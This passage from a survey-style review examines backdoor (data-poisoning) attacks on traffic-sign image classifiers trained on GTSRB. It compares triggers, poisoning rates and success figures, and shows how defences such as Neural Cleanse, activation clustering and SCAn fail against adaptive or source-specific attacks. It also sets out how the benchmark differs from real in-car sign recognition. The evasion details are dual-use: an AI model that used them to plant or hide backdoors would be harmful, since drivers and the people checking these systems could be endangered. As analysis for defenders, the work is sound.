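| *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* | 2025 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |

These papers are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the field uses GTSRB. But every row includes CIFAR-10, and no row includes a second road-sign dataset. This supports the idea that many researchers choose GTSRB to supplement CIFAR-10 rather than because they are studying cars.

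Papers that use both GTSRB and CIFAR-10 also often give GTSRB less attention. Pang and colleagues mainly report results for CIFAR-10 and put most of those for other datasets in an appendix. Nguyen and Tran tested whether their triggers survived smoothing and a reduced range of colours, but report these tests only for CIFAR-10. A camera can blur a real sign or change its colours, so GTSRB would have been the more natural dataset for this.

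### What the choice has going for it

Many questions about backdoors depend little on whether the images resemble what a car's camera records. A researcher may want to know how many poisoned images it takes to implant a backdoor, whether the trigger's position matters, or which part of the network responds to the trigger. Researchers usually train two networks that differ in one respect and compare them. Any peculiarity of GTSRB affects both networks, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

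Li, Xue and colleagues tested whether wrong labels alone would produce the effect by relabelling the same kind of images as in their attack but leaving out the hidden text. The network trained on these images put almost none of the test images in the target class, so the network in the actual attack had learned to respond to the text. A control like this is easy to add when training takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it because the images are public. Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, had to photograph ten people wearing their triggers.

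A second dataset also guards against methods that work only on CIFAR-10. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, the researchers adjusted the defences on CIFAR-10 and then applied them to GTSRB unchanged. A real defender may also be unable to adjust a defence, because they don't know what attack to expect. The test is demanding because the datasets differ in subject, number of classes and class sizes, and it would be just as useful if the images didn't show real road signs.

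## What have stamped-trigger experiments on it found?

Most stamped triggers work on GTSRB. By mislabelling at most 0.5% of the training images, researchers have made networks assign more than 85% of triggered test images to a class they chose, and the networks still classified ordinary signs about as well as before. Some triggers do much worse, and most triggers could not be reproduced on a road.

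### Opaque patches

A small opaque patch is the simplest trigger and one of the most reliable. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a 99.5% attack success rate and 97.8% clean accuracy after stamping one on 0.5% of the training images, or about 196 in the usual training set. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes four large networks backdoored with a white triangle covering 3.5% of the image. The triangle worked on at least 99.3% of the test images in each, and no network lost more than 0.6 percentage points of clean accuracy.

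A patch can be too small to work as a trigger. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), a single altered pixel in the corner had an attack success rate of 67% on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on GTSRB. When the researchers added five other triggers to the same GTSRB training set, the pixel's success rate rose above 90%. They suspect that one of these triggers, a larger patch in the same corner, had made the network sensitive to that corner.

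The attacker also needs to poison several kinds of sign, because a backdoor made by altering only pictures of stop signs would work much less reliably on other signs. Tang and colleagues stamped a box on 200 images from one class, which is 0.5% of the training set. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of test images from that class, but on 54.6% of test images overall. Poisoning 2,000 images from the same class raised the overall figure to 67.1%, whereas poisoning 2,000 images spread over ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

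Even with 200 poisoned images from a single class, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of pictures that were stamped with the box but showed none of the 43 signs, so the network had clearly learned to recognise the box. On a real sign of another class, that sign's features presumably weakened the box's effect.

A sticker is the obvious physical counterpart of a stamped patch. But the patch always covers the same pixels, often beside the sign, and even a small shift in its position can affect whether the trigger works.

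### Faint blends and stripes

Qi and colleagues also blended a picture over the whole image at 20% opacity. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 86.4% and clean accuracy was 97.6%. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* reports attack success rates of 98.5% for blended random noise, almost 100% for a blended regular dimple pattern, and 99.7% for a trigger that slightly strengthens certain wave patterns in the image.

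The attacker relabels the poisoned images in all of these attacks. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, left the labels alone and added faint vertical stripes to images that already belonged to the target class. The change in brightness at column j of an image with m columns is:

v(j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

The trigger's frequency, f, was 6, which gives six light and six dark bands across the image. Its amplitude, Δ, was 20 in training, so no pixel became more than 20 steps brighter or darker on a scale of 255.

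The attacker wants the stripes to be enough for the network to choose the target class, but not required. If too few of the target-class images carry stripes, the network ignores the stripes, but if too many do, it relies on them and doesn't learn what the sign itself looks like.

Barni and colleagues used the 16 largest GTSRB classes and poisoned 20% of the target class. Each class had about 1,000 training images, so this was about 200 images, or 1.25% of their training set. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% for every class.

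The attack was only partly successful, even though the stripes were stronger in testing than in training. With a speed limit as the target, the success rate was 73% at the lowest reported test strength and 83% at the highest. With a danger sign as the target, it rose from 26% to 78%. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven classes on which it worked best. Fifteen classes were open to attack, and if the trigger never worked on the other eight, the reported 83% would fall to 39% across all fifteen.

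The 2024 experiments measured attack success on images from every class except the target. The striped trigger reached a success rate of 57%, well below that of the blended triggers, whose poisoned images were mislabeled.

Like other whole-image patterns, these have no close counterpart on a road, since stripes printed on a sign would stop at its edge.

### Hidden text

Li, Xue and colleagues used a much fainter trigger, text hidden in the lowest digits of the pixel values, and networks still learned to detect it. Each of their GTSRB attacks poisoned images from one class and was tested on that class. The success rate was 92.6% for getting stop signs classified as speed limits, 96.4% for speed limits as warning signs, and 98.9% for warning signs as stop signs. Clean accuracy was about 97% in each case, within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained on the same wrong labels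 without the text.

This trigger exists only in an image file. The hidden text changes the brightness values far less than a passing cloud would.

### Patterns made for each image

Nguyen and Tran trained a second network, g, to draw a different trigger for each image. During training, 10% of the images received their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% received a trigger drawn for a different image and kept their true label, which taught the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. To stop g from drawing the same pattern every time, the training also penalised this ratio for pairs of images x and x′:

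‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The ratio is large when two different images get nearly the same trigger.

One attack tested on GTSRB gives each image its own trigger. Its success rate was 99.84%, and the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 99.27%. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier still named the sign correctly 96.8% of the time. This attacker runs the whole training process and hands over a finished network, but Qi and colleagues showed that poisoning the data can be enough. With such triggers on 0.3% of the training images, their network classified every triggered test image as the target class.

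A printed sticker cannot reproduce the pattern on a road, because the attacker would have to compute it from a picture the camera has not yet taken and change it for every frame as the car approached.

The WaNet attack, which warps the whole image, seems to need more poisoned images than other attacks when the attacker controls only the data. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training images for WaNet, compared with 0.3% for their main attacks. A dent would make a real sign look warped, but WaNet also warps the sign's surroundings.

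### Is GTSRB harder to attack than CIFAR-10?

Li, Xue and colleagues appear to have found that their hidden text needed a much higher poisoning rate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. It took a rate of 0.22 to reach 95.11% success on GTSRB, but only 0.04 to reach 96.6% on CIFAR-10.

However, these rates are shares of the one class that supplied the poisoned images, not of the whole training set. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 4% is 200 images. An average GTSRB class has about 912, so 22% is about 200 images. The exact GTSRB number depends on which class was poisoned, but the two attacks may have needed about the same number of images.

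Another of their experiments is better evidence that GTSRB can be harder to attack than CIFAR-10. They added a faint computed pattern to images from all classes and varied its strength, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 90% at every strength they tested, but on GTSRB it passed 80% only when the strength exceeded 9, close to the top of their range.

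Qi and colleagues ran several attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. The poisoning rate in the table covers only the mislabelled images, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.3% for every attack.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate, GTSRB | Clean accuracy, GTSRB | Attack success, GTSRB | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 0.5% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Faint blend | 0.3% | 97.6% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
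| Pattern made for each image | 0.3% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.3% | 97.8% | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.5% | 97.8% | 63.1% | 97.5% |

The researchers designed the last two attacks themselves to make poisoned images harder for a defender to separate from clean ones. In the adaptive patch attack, each poisoned training image carries one of four semi-transparent patches. A third of these images get the target label and the rest keep their true labels, so the network cannot simply learn to assign every patched image to the target class. At test time, the attacker adds two fully opaque patches to each image, which gives a stronger signal than any in the training images.

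This attack was much weaker on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even with a higher poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues attributed this to GTSRB's larger number of classes, but they did not test that explanation separately, and other results in the same paper count against it. When they stayed with CIFAR-10 and changed only the network, to the widely used VGG-16, the success rate fell to 63.6%, almost the same as on GTSRB. On a ten-class dataset of larger photographs, it was 85.7%, at twice the poisoning rate used on GTSRB. The adaptive blend attack did better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

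Qi and colleagues also used a different pair of patches at test time on GTSRB because of the unequal classes and the rotation in training. This change alone could greatly affect the success rate. On CIFAR-10, switching to a different pair lowered it from 97.5% to 86.5%, and using a single patch lowered it to 25.6%.

Rotation affects patches near the edge most. If a 3 × 3 patch sits in the corner of a 32 × 32 image and the training program rotates the image by 10 degrees, the patch moves about 3.6 pixels and its centre ends up just outside the frame. The network would then train on many poisoned images with most of the trigger missing. Shifting or mirroring CIFAR-10 images also moves the patch, but a mirrored corner patch stays fully visible. The ordinary patch still reached 99.5%, so rotation alone is not a great obstacle.

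Clean accuracy is less informative when classes differ in size. Nguyen and Tran chose the 20 km/h speed limit class as their target, and it is one of the smallest, with only 60 test images. A network that misread all of them would lose just 0.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, so researchers would need to report the target class's accuracy separately to check for such damage.

### Neural Cleanse

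Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest trigger for each class, inspects a finished network and needs some clean images, but not the training data. For each class c, it adjusts the trigger image t and the mask α from the stamping formula to make this sum small:

Σᵢ L(f((1 − α) ⊗ xᵢ + α ⊗ t), c) + λ‖α‖₁

The first part is small when the network assigns the stamped images to class c. The second part adds up the values in the mask, so it is small when the trigger covers little of the image. The number λ sets the balance between them.

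The search should find a smaller trigger for a backdoored class than for a normal one, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to a small trigger. For a normal class, the trigger should have to be large enough to cover much of the original sign.

On GTSRB, the search produces 43 mask sizes, one per class. Neural Cleanse then calculates how unusual the smallest one is:

anomaly index = |smallest − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

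The MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose a network with five classes gives mask sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 10, so the MAD is 10. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is 58 / 14.8, or about 3.9. The method treats any index above 2 as a backdoor.

The defence works well against some ordinary triggers on GTSRB. In the 2024 experiments, cleaning a network with it cut the patch's success rate from 90.4% to 0.4%, and cut the rates for both blends and the wave-pattern trigger to zero. It had no effect on the striped trigger, whose success rate stayed at 57%. On CIFAR-10 it missed the patch and one of the blends. GTSRB's larger number of classes may have helped. With only two classes, the index is 0.67 for every network.

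But having more classes also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* treats an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to indicate a backdoor. If the mask sizes of clean classes follow a bell curve and vary independently, a given class has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The chance that at least one class does so is about 63% with 43 classes and about 21% with ten.

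Tang and colleagues got many false alarms when they tested Neural Cleanse on a source-specific backdoor, where the trigger is meant to work only on signs from one class. To create it, they stamped the trigger on images from that class, equal to 2% of the training set, and changed their labels. They also stamped it on images from other classes, up to 1% of the training set, but left those labels correct. In one version, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the chosen class and 4.7% of images from other classes.

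Researchers trained 1,376 backdoored networks on GTSRB, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class in only 89 of them (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 non-target classes, more than two per network on average. That is 5.4% of all non-target classes, so it was hardly more likely to flag the true target class than any other.

Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that work on images of every class, so its inventors did not claim that it could detect source-specific backdoors. Nguyen and Tran's attack got past it for a similar reason, since no single pattern works on all images. The re-test in *Towards A Critical Evaluation* is stronger evidence against Neural Cleanse because it used the small, fixed triggers that the method should find. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and backdoored versions of VGG19 and ResNet101 as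 backdoored, and both versions of Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152 as clean. It therefore failed to tell the two versions apart for all four of these large networks, though the re-test used only one pair for each design, so chance may have played a part.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a much larger test of such detectors in its TrojAI programme. For the early rounds on images, the organisers used invented traffic signs instead of GTSRB. They trained many classifiers on images in which software had pasted these signs onto photographs of road scenes, and planted backdoors in about half of the networks, which participants then had to identify. Inventing the signs let the organisers produce as many images as they needed and vary the classes and triggers at will. The triggers were still digital, so the programme did not test whether a trigger would still work when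 photographed.

### Filtering the training data by internal features

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Activation clustering, a method from 2018, first trains a network on the suspect data, then records the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for each training image. These outputs summarise the features the network uses to classify the image.

If the target class is the 50 km/h sign, for example, its clean images have the features of that sign, while a poisoned stop sign has mainly the features of the trigger. The method reduces each image's list of numbers to ten and splits every class into two groups of similar images. If the groups in a class are clearly separate and one is small, the defender removes the small group and trains a new network on the remaining images.

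In the 2024 GTSRB experiments, this lowered the patch's success rate from 90.4% to 0.2%, but the success rates of both blends and the wave-pattern trigger stayed at 97% or more.

Tang and colleagues found that their source-specific attack defeats this method, because the network has to consider the original sign as well as the trigger, and the two groups overlap. They proposed a more sensitive filter, SCAn. It treats the features of an image as the sum of two parts:

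r = μ + ε

Here μ stands for the kind of sign and ε for variation such as lighting and angle. SCAn assumes that this variation is similar in all classes, so it can estimate it from a small set of clean images. It then tests whether one value of μ or two fits the images in a class better. A better fit with two suggests that the class contains both genuine and poisoned images.

Qi and colleagues re-tested both filters on GTSRB, along with two others, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which the features of a class vary and discards the images furthest along it. SPECTRE is a later and statistically more careful version of this idea. The table shows the share of mislabelled images each filter removed.

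| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 97.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Faint blend | 84.8% | 70.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pattern made for each image | 75.9% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| Source-specific patch | 0.0% | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.0% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.0% | 74.4% | 35.6% | 0.0% |

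All four filters catch the ordinary patch, but the results for the other attacks are poor. SCAn removed none of the images from the source-specific attack, which it was built to detect. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues poisoned only 0.3% of the images, compared with 2% for Tang and colleagues, so the group of poisoned images was much smaller.

On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed a smaller share of the poisoned images than on GTSRB for every attack in the table, and activation clustering did better on some attacks and worse on others. However, SCAn removed every poisoned image in the source-specific attack, and SPECTRE removed more than 96% of the poisoned images in each of the six existing attacks tested. SPECTRE discards images only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it removes no poisoned images if it picks the wrong class. GTSRB has 43 classes, which leaves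 more wrong ones to pick than CIFAR-10 does, and that would explain the zeros in the last column.

Spectral signatures looks best in the table, but it also discards many clean images. Qi and colleagues set it to remove 1.5 times the number of mislabelled images from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. With 0.3% of the images mislabelled, this removes 4.5% of the training set if there are ten classes (10 × 1.5 × 0.3%), but up to 19% if there are 43. The measured loss of clean images on GTSRB was about 18%, and about 25% for the two patch attacks with more mislabelled images. Removing the same number from each class, about 176 at the 0.3% rate, would also nearly empty a class with 200 training images.

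These figures may even overstate how well the defences work. Qi and colleagues noticed that random changes to the images during training, such as rotation, could strongly affect the filters. They therefore trained networks with and without such changes and reported whichever result was better for the defence, but a real defender would not know which to choose.

### Several backdoors at once

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* covers the harder case of several different triggers in one training set. The researchers put six triggers into GTSRB, each with its own target class, and poisoned about 10% of the images in total. The network learned all six, and its clean accuracy dropped only slightly. The existing defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, still left an average attack success rate of 84.28%.

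They suggest that Neural Cleanse fails here because backdooring several classes lowers the median mask size, so none of those classes stands out. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where they attacked seven of the ten classes, but less convincing for GTSRB, where 37 of the 43 classes were untouched and should have kept the median high.

The BaDLoss defence tracks how quickly the network learns each training image. Some triggers are easier to learn than an ordinary sign and some are harder, so the method looks for a difference in either direction. It compares every image with 250 images known to be clean, discards the 40% that differ most, and trains a new network on the rest. In its developers' tests, this reduced the average attack success rate on GTSRB to 10.29%.

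BaDLoss performs less well against one trigger at a time. The random-noise blend still worked on 67% of GTSRB test images, and the average success rate over all six triggers was 32.7%, compared with 9.7% for Neural Cleanse. BaDLoss also lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 94.7% on average, or about 370 more misread signs in the test set. The researchers warn that it may discard too many images from small classes, because the network learns those images less steadily even when they are clean.

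## What does sign recognition in a car do that the benchmark leaves out?

GTSRB tests only whether a network can name the sign in an image already cropped to a single sign. A car's camera takes pictures of the whole street many times a second, so the software must also find any signs in them, ignore things that only look like signs, and work out whether each sign applies to the car.

| Stage | What the car does | What GTSRB supplies | What GTSRB omits |
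|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Photographs the street | A thin margin around each sign | The rest of the street |
| Finding candidates | Marks regions that may contain a sign | Boxes drawn by people | The search |
| Rejecting non-signs | Discards advertisements, stickers and reflections | Nothing | Any image without a sign |
| Naming | Assigns a class | 51,840 labelled images in 43 classes | Night, rare signs, foreign signs |
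| Combining frames | Links views of the same sign | Tracks of 30 images, in the training set | Missed detections, and tracks in the test set |
| Checking the map | Compares the sign with a stored speed limit | Nothing | The car's position and the map |
| Display or action | Shows the limit or changes the car's speed | Nothing | Everything that follows the naming |

### Finding a sign in the full frame

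GTSRB has a companion dataset for finding signs in full images, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB). Ruhr University Bochum's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013) describes 900 images, 600 for training and 300 for testing. Each contains zero to six signs, measuring 16 to 128 pixels. According to *GTSDB Dataset*, a summary on the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja, the researchers recorded the images near Bochum in spring and autumn 2010. They cropped the images to 1360 × 800 pixels because the lower part mostly showed the front of the car. The dates and original resolution match those of GTSRB, so the two datasets probably come from the same series of drives.

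A frame of that size has 1,088,000 pixels. The smallest signs cover 16 × 16 = 256 of them, or about 0.02%, and the largest cover 128 × 128 = 16,384, or about 1.5%. The average 50 km/h sign in Dataset Ninja's statistics covers 0.22% of the frame. The sign in the 31 × 31 pixel GTSRB example covers about 42% of its image, nearly 200 times that share.

GTSRB contains signs this small, so it covers the difficulty of reading them, but a person had already found every one. Detectors are most likely to miss small signs. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) tested Fast R-CNN, a detector then in wide use, on Chinese street images. Fast R-CNN found 86% of the signs larger than 96 pixels but only 24% of those up to 32 pixels. It relies on a separate program to suggest regions to examine, and such programs often failed to suggest the small signs. A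 network the team designed for small objects found 87% of the small signs.

The resolution of the frame also affects how well a detector finds small signs. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) measured detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the signs and raises fewer false alarms. On signs with an area below 32 × 32 pixels, their best detector scored 74.0 when the longer side of the frame could be up to 4,000 pixels, and 56.6 when the limit was 2,048. Carmakers have a reason to shrink frames because it saves computing time, but this would also shrink a small trigger on a distant sign.

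GTSDB itself became too easy within a few years. Zhu and colleagues note that existing methods had reached perfect or near-perfect results on it, partly because it only tests detection of signs in a few broad categories, such as prohibitions or warnings. It is also small, with 1,206 signs in total, fewer than the number of physical signs in the GTSRB training set.

People who reuse GTSDB also need to check the labels. Dataset Ninja's copy has labels for only 852 signs, close to the 846 in the official training set, and 394 of its 900 images have no labels. The 300 test images therefore seem to be unlabelled in this copy. Treating every unlabelled image as a road without signs would train a detector to ignore real signs.

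### Rejecting things that are not signs

GTSRB has no class for images without a sign. A network trained on it gives each image 43 scores, one per class, that add up to 1, and outputs the class with the highest score. It therefore classifies even a brick wall as a sign. An engineer could set the software to ignore outputs with low scores, but nothing in the training data trains the network to give a wall low scores.

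Suppose someone used such a classifier to search a GTSDB frame by sliding a 32 × 32 pixel window across it. The window fits in 1,329 × 769 positions, or slightly more than a million. Even if the classifier could answer "no sign" and did so correctly 99.9% of the time, it would report about 1,000 false signs in every frame. Modern detectors don't examine each window separately, but the imbalance remains because almost nothing in front of a car is a sign.

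Some objects on a street look very much like traffic signs. Ertler and colleagues mention advertisements, banners and billboards, and their annotators used a special mark for objects that resemble signs but aren't, such as stickers on cars and reflections. Zhu and colleagues put lookalikes in an "other" class. On images that contained signs, their detector found 94% of the signs, and 84% of its detections were correct. They also tested it on 90,000 images without any signs, about as many as a camera records in an hour at 25 frames a second, and report no false detections. Avoiding false detections on streets without signs therefore seems manageable, at least for images from the same source as the training data.

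Attackers can exploit the detection stage directly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that detectors mistake for a particular sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. These pictures are adversarial examples, not backdoors, but an attacker could use a backdoor for the same purpose. GTSRB can't be used to measure how often such an attack works, because it has no images of billboards or vans.

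The lack of a "not a sign" class also limits what a backdoor can do on GTSRB. If a classifier had that class, an attacker could choose it as the target, and the car would ignore a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it. On GTSRB, an attacker can only make the classifier mistake one sign for another. The missing class may also make backdoors look more effective than they would be in a car. The stamped box that Tang and colleagues used worked on nearly all pictures without a GTSRB sign, but their network had never learned to reject anything. A network trained on thousands of pictures of walls, trees and shop fronts might have resisted better.

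### Naming the sign

GTSRB was made for the naming stage, but its 43 classes and recording conditions cover only some of the signs and conditions a car encounters.

The research team filmed by day. At night, the car's headlights may provide most of the light on a sign, and a coloured sticker on it can look quite different. GTSDB adds some images from dusk. Zhao and colleagues' TS-1M, a collection of more than a million images, includes night, fog and backlight, but none of their special tests separates the night images from the rest.

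The benchmark leaves out rare signs because its team removed classes with too few examples. Zhao and colleagues kept rare classes in their dataset, and their results suggest that this choice affects measured accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 92.6% of all their test images correctly, but 83.8% of those from classes with fewer than 40 test images. For images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, the figure was 87.7%. These figures may be too high. The researchers kept each photograph with its altered copies when they divided the data, but different photographs of the same physical sign may still have ended up in both the training and test sets.

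Signs in other countries differ in colour, lettering and design. To test how this affects accuracy, Zhao and colleagues trained 19 models on their collection without GTSRB or any other images from the same region, and tested them on GTSRB. Accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%, compared with about 98% or more for networks trained on GTSRB itself. The same kind of test on Polish signs gave 84.6% for ResNet-50 and 97.2% for CLIP, which had been pretrained on pictures paired with text. Because these models were trained on signs from many countries, a network trained only on GTSRB's German signs would probably do worse abroad than they did on German signs.

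GTSRB also has no classes for supplementary signs, the small plates below a main sign that limit when or to whom it applies. If an 80 km/h sign has a "when wet" plate, a classifier that outputs "80" is correct under GTSRB, but a car that displays 80 as the limit on a dry day is wrong. The dataset also has no separate classes for electronic signs, which show the limit in lights and can change it within hours. An attacker can't easily put a sticker on an overhead electronic sign, so some of the signs a car relies on are harder to attack this way than those in GTSRB.

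Finally, every image in GTSRB has a definite label, but many signs on real streets can't be given one. The annotators of the Mapillary dataset marked 85,122 of 257,543 signs, or 33%, as impossible to classify, for example because they were too small, too blurred or mostly hidden. GTSRB also contains very poor images, but its annotators could presumably identify a distant sign from later frames in the same track. Mapillary's annotators usually had only one view of each sign, because the team chose photographs taken far apart. A car also has only one view when a sign first appears, and gets a series of views like GTSRB's as it approaches.

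### Combining frames and checking the map

A car sees the same sign in many frames, so its software can link them into a track and wait until several give the same result. Researchers can study this with GTSRB's training tracks, but a car's own tracks are messier because its detector may miss the sign in some frames or confuse it with a second sign on the same pole. Some cars also keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack that succeeds in a single frame can have a lasting effect.

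The system can then compare the sign with a map. *On-road driving*, a page by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, says speed assistance systems use both cameras and digital maps to display the current limit. A map could prevent some attacks. If a sticker makes a 30 km/h sign in a town centre look like 120 km/h, the system could reject the camera's reading because it conflicts with the map.

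Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, doubt that maps offer much protection. They point out that map data is often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones. They also expect that a car that detects a 20 km/h sign where the map has 80 km/h will probably brake anyway. The point about missing or outdated maps is convincing, since the camera should overrule the map when a limit is temporary. They give no measurements to support their prediction about braking, and manufacturers may handle such conflicts differently.

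A map of speed limits also does little against the most common example in backdoor research, a sticker that makes the car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the car reads the stop sign as 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 50, the reading agrees with the map. The map would reveal the error only if it also recorded the stop sign.

Sign recognition can also supply data for a map. In a road test, Zhao and colleagues built a map from recognised signs, recording each sign's class and the text of its rule at a location. If a carmaker collected map data this way, one car's misreading of a sign with a sticker on it could affect cars that never encountered the sticker, unless the system first compared reports from several cars.

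### Larger datasets of full frames

Researchers who want to study the earlier stages can use much larger collections than GTSDB. Zhu and colleagues made Tsinghua-Tencent 100K from street panoramas of five Chinese cities. Ertler and colleagues made theirs from street photographs that members of the public uploaded to Mapillary.

| | GTSRB | GTSDB | Tsinghua-Tencent 100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
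| Images | 51,840 crops | 900 frames | 100,000 frames | 100,000 frames, of which 52,453 are fully labelled |
| Image size in pixels | up to about 250 × 250 | 1360 × 800 | 2048 × 2048 | about 1 million to over 16 million in total |
| Labelled signs | 51,840 views of 1,728 signs | 1,206 | about 30,000 | 257,543 in the fully labelled images |
| Sign classes | 43 | 43 | 221, of which 45 have more than 100 examples | 313 |
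| Region | Germany | Around Bochum | China | Worldwide |

Only 10,000 of the images in Tsinghua-Tencent 100K contain signs. Zhu and colleagues included the images without signs to test whether a detector can tell signs from similar objects. The panoramas are about 10 metres apart, so successive views of a sign differ more than neighbouring video frames in GTSRB. But Ertler and colleagues note that all the Tsinghua-Tencent images come from a single type of camera setup, while their own come from cameras by more than 200 manufacturers. They also drew fixed shares of their images from every inhabited continent, such as 20% from Europe and 10% from Africa, and covered both towns and countryside.

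Only 82,724 (32%) of the labelled signs in the Mapillary images belong to one of the 313 classes. The rest include the unclassifiable signs, direction signs, highway shields and signs for which the annotators found no matching template. A detector has to find these too, though it may label them "other sign".

In full frames, the poisoning rate depends on whether you count images or signs, a distinction that doesn't arise with GTSRB because each image shows one sign. The fully labelled Mapillary images contain almost five signs each on average. If an attacker poisons one sign in each of 1% of these images, the poisoning rate is 1% by images but only about 0.2% by signs. The network also learns from correctly labelled signs in the same images as the poisoned ones.

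None of these datasets gives a complete picture of driving. They consist mostly of separate photographs, and Tsinghua-Tencent's panoramas were stitched together from several cameras' images and corrected for exposure. None of them includes the car's map or its decision. They are better than GTSRB for testing whether a car would find a sign and reject a lookalike, but GTSRB has more views of each sign.

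### Designs that classify a crop

GTSRB arguably leaves out less than all this suggests. Some systems have two stages: a detector that only finds signs, and a separate classifier that receives a small crop of each sign, much like a GTSRB image. A one-stage system uses a single network to find and classify signs in the whole frame.

Zimmer and colleagues used both one-stage and two-stage designs in their experiments. Their attack shines patterns of near-infrared light onto signs, using light that many cameras can detect but people cannot see. For two-stage designs, they trained the classifiers on GTSRB and LISA, a set of American signs. For one-stage designs, they used Mapillary images to train YOLOv8, a fast general-purpose detector, to recognise nine classes of stop and speed limit signs. They write that one-stage designs are efficient with few classes but get worse as the number grows,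 so two-stage designs are more suitable for a full set of road signs.

Experiments with the Mapillary data support this. Ertler and colleagues first tried to extend a single detector to all 313 classes and found the results unacceptable. They then used a detector that only locates signs, followed by a small separate classifier, and reached an average precision of 83.4 across the classes. On Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, the same approach scored 89.9, compared with 81.6 for the single network of Zhu and colleagues. The two teams' detectors found signs about equally well, so the separate classifier probably explains most of the difference.

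The term "two-stage" can be confusing, because Ma and colleagues use it for detectors such as Faster R-CNN. That network also proposes regions and then classifies them, but it does both within one model, using features computed from the whole frame. It has no separate classifier to train on GTSRB.

Even where a separate classifier exists, GTSRB differs from its real input in two ways. First, the crops in GTSRB come from boxes drawn by people, while those in a car come from a detector. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the overlap between the two boxes is more than half of the area they cover together. A box of the right size can be off by almost a third of the sign's width and still meet this standard:

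overlap / total area = (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5

A crop that far off would cut away a sticker near the edge of the sign. In a GTSRB experiment, the stamped patch is always inside the image, unless a random shift during training moves it out.

Second, the detector sometimes passes on things that aren't signs, and the classifier has to reject them. Ertler and colleagues trained their classifier on crops from the detector as well as hand-drawn ones. A quarter of the images in each training batch showed background, and the network had an extra output for whether the crop contained a sign. A classifier trained only on GTSRB would lack this safeguard.

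Neither difference would necessarily stop a backdoor. In a two-stage design, the chance that an attack succeeds on a frame is:

P(success) = P(sign found) × P(target class, if found)

The detector of Zhu and colleagues found 94% of signs, and the attack in the earlier GTSRB example had a success rate of 97.7%. If the sticker doesn't affect the detector and the crops are as good as GTSRB's, the attack works on 0.94 × 0.977, or about 92%, of frames. The search alone therefore lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. The effects of the crops and the sticker itself are less certain.

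For one-stage designs, GTSRB is a much poorer substitute. Zimmer and colleagues note that the background can strongly influence such a network, so they placed signs against many different backgrounds when computing their patterns. They also had a different goal. A detector reports a sign only if its highest class score exceeds a threshold τ:

maxᵢ fᵢ(x) > τ

To hide a sign, an attacker only needs to push all the scores below the threshold τ, without making a wrong class score highest. Attack success rates for hiding a sign and for changing its label therefore measure different things, even on the same photographs.

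### What cars on sale have to do

European rules concentrate on speed limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the test procedures and technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance that must be met before authorities approve a vehicle type. According to the European Transport Safety Council's article *Euro NCAP* (2026), the system has been mandatory for new vehicle types since 2022. Recognising speed limits is therefore no longer just optional in Europe, but the requirement does not test whether a car recognises a stop sign.

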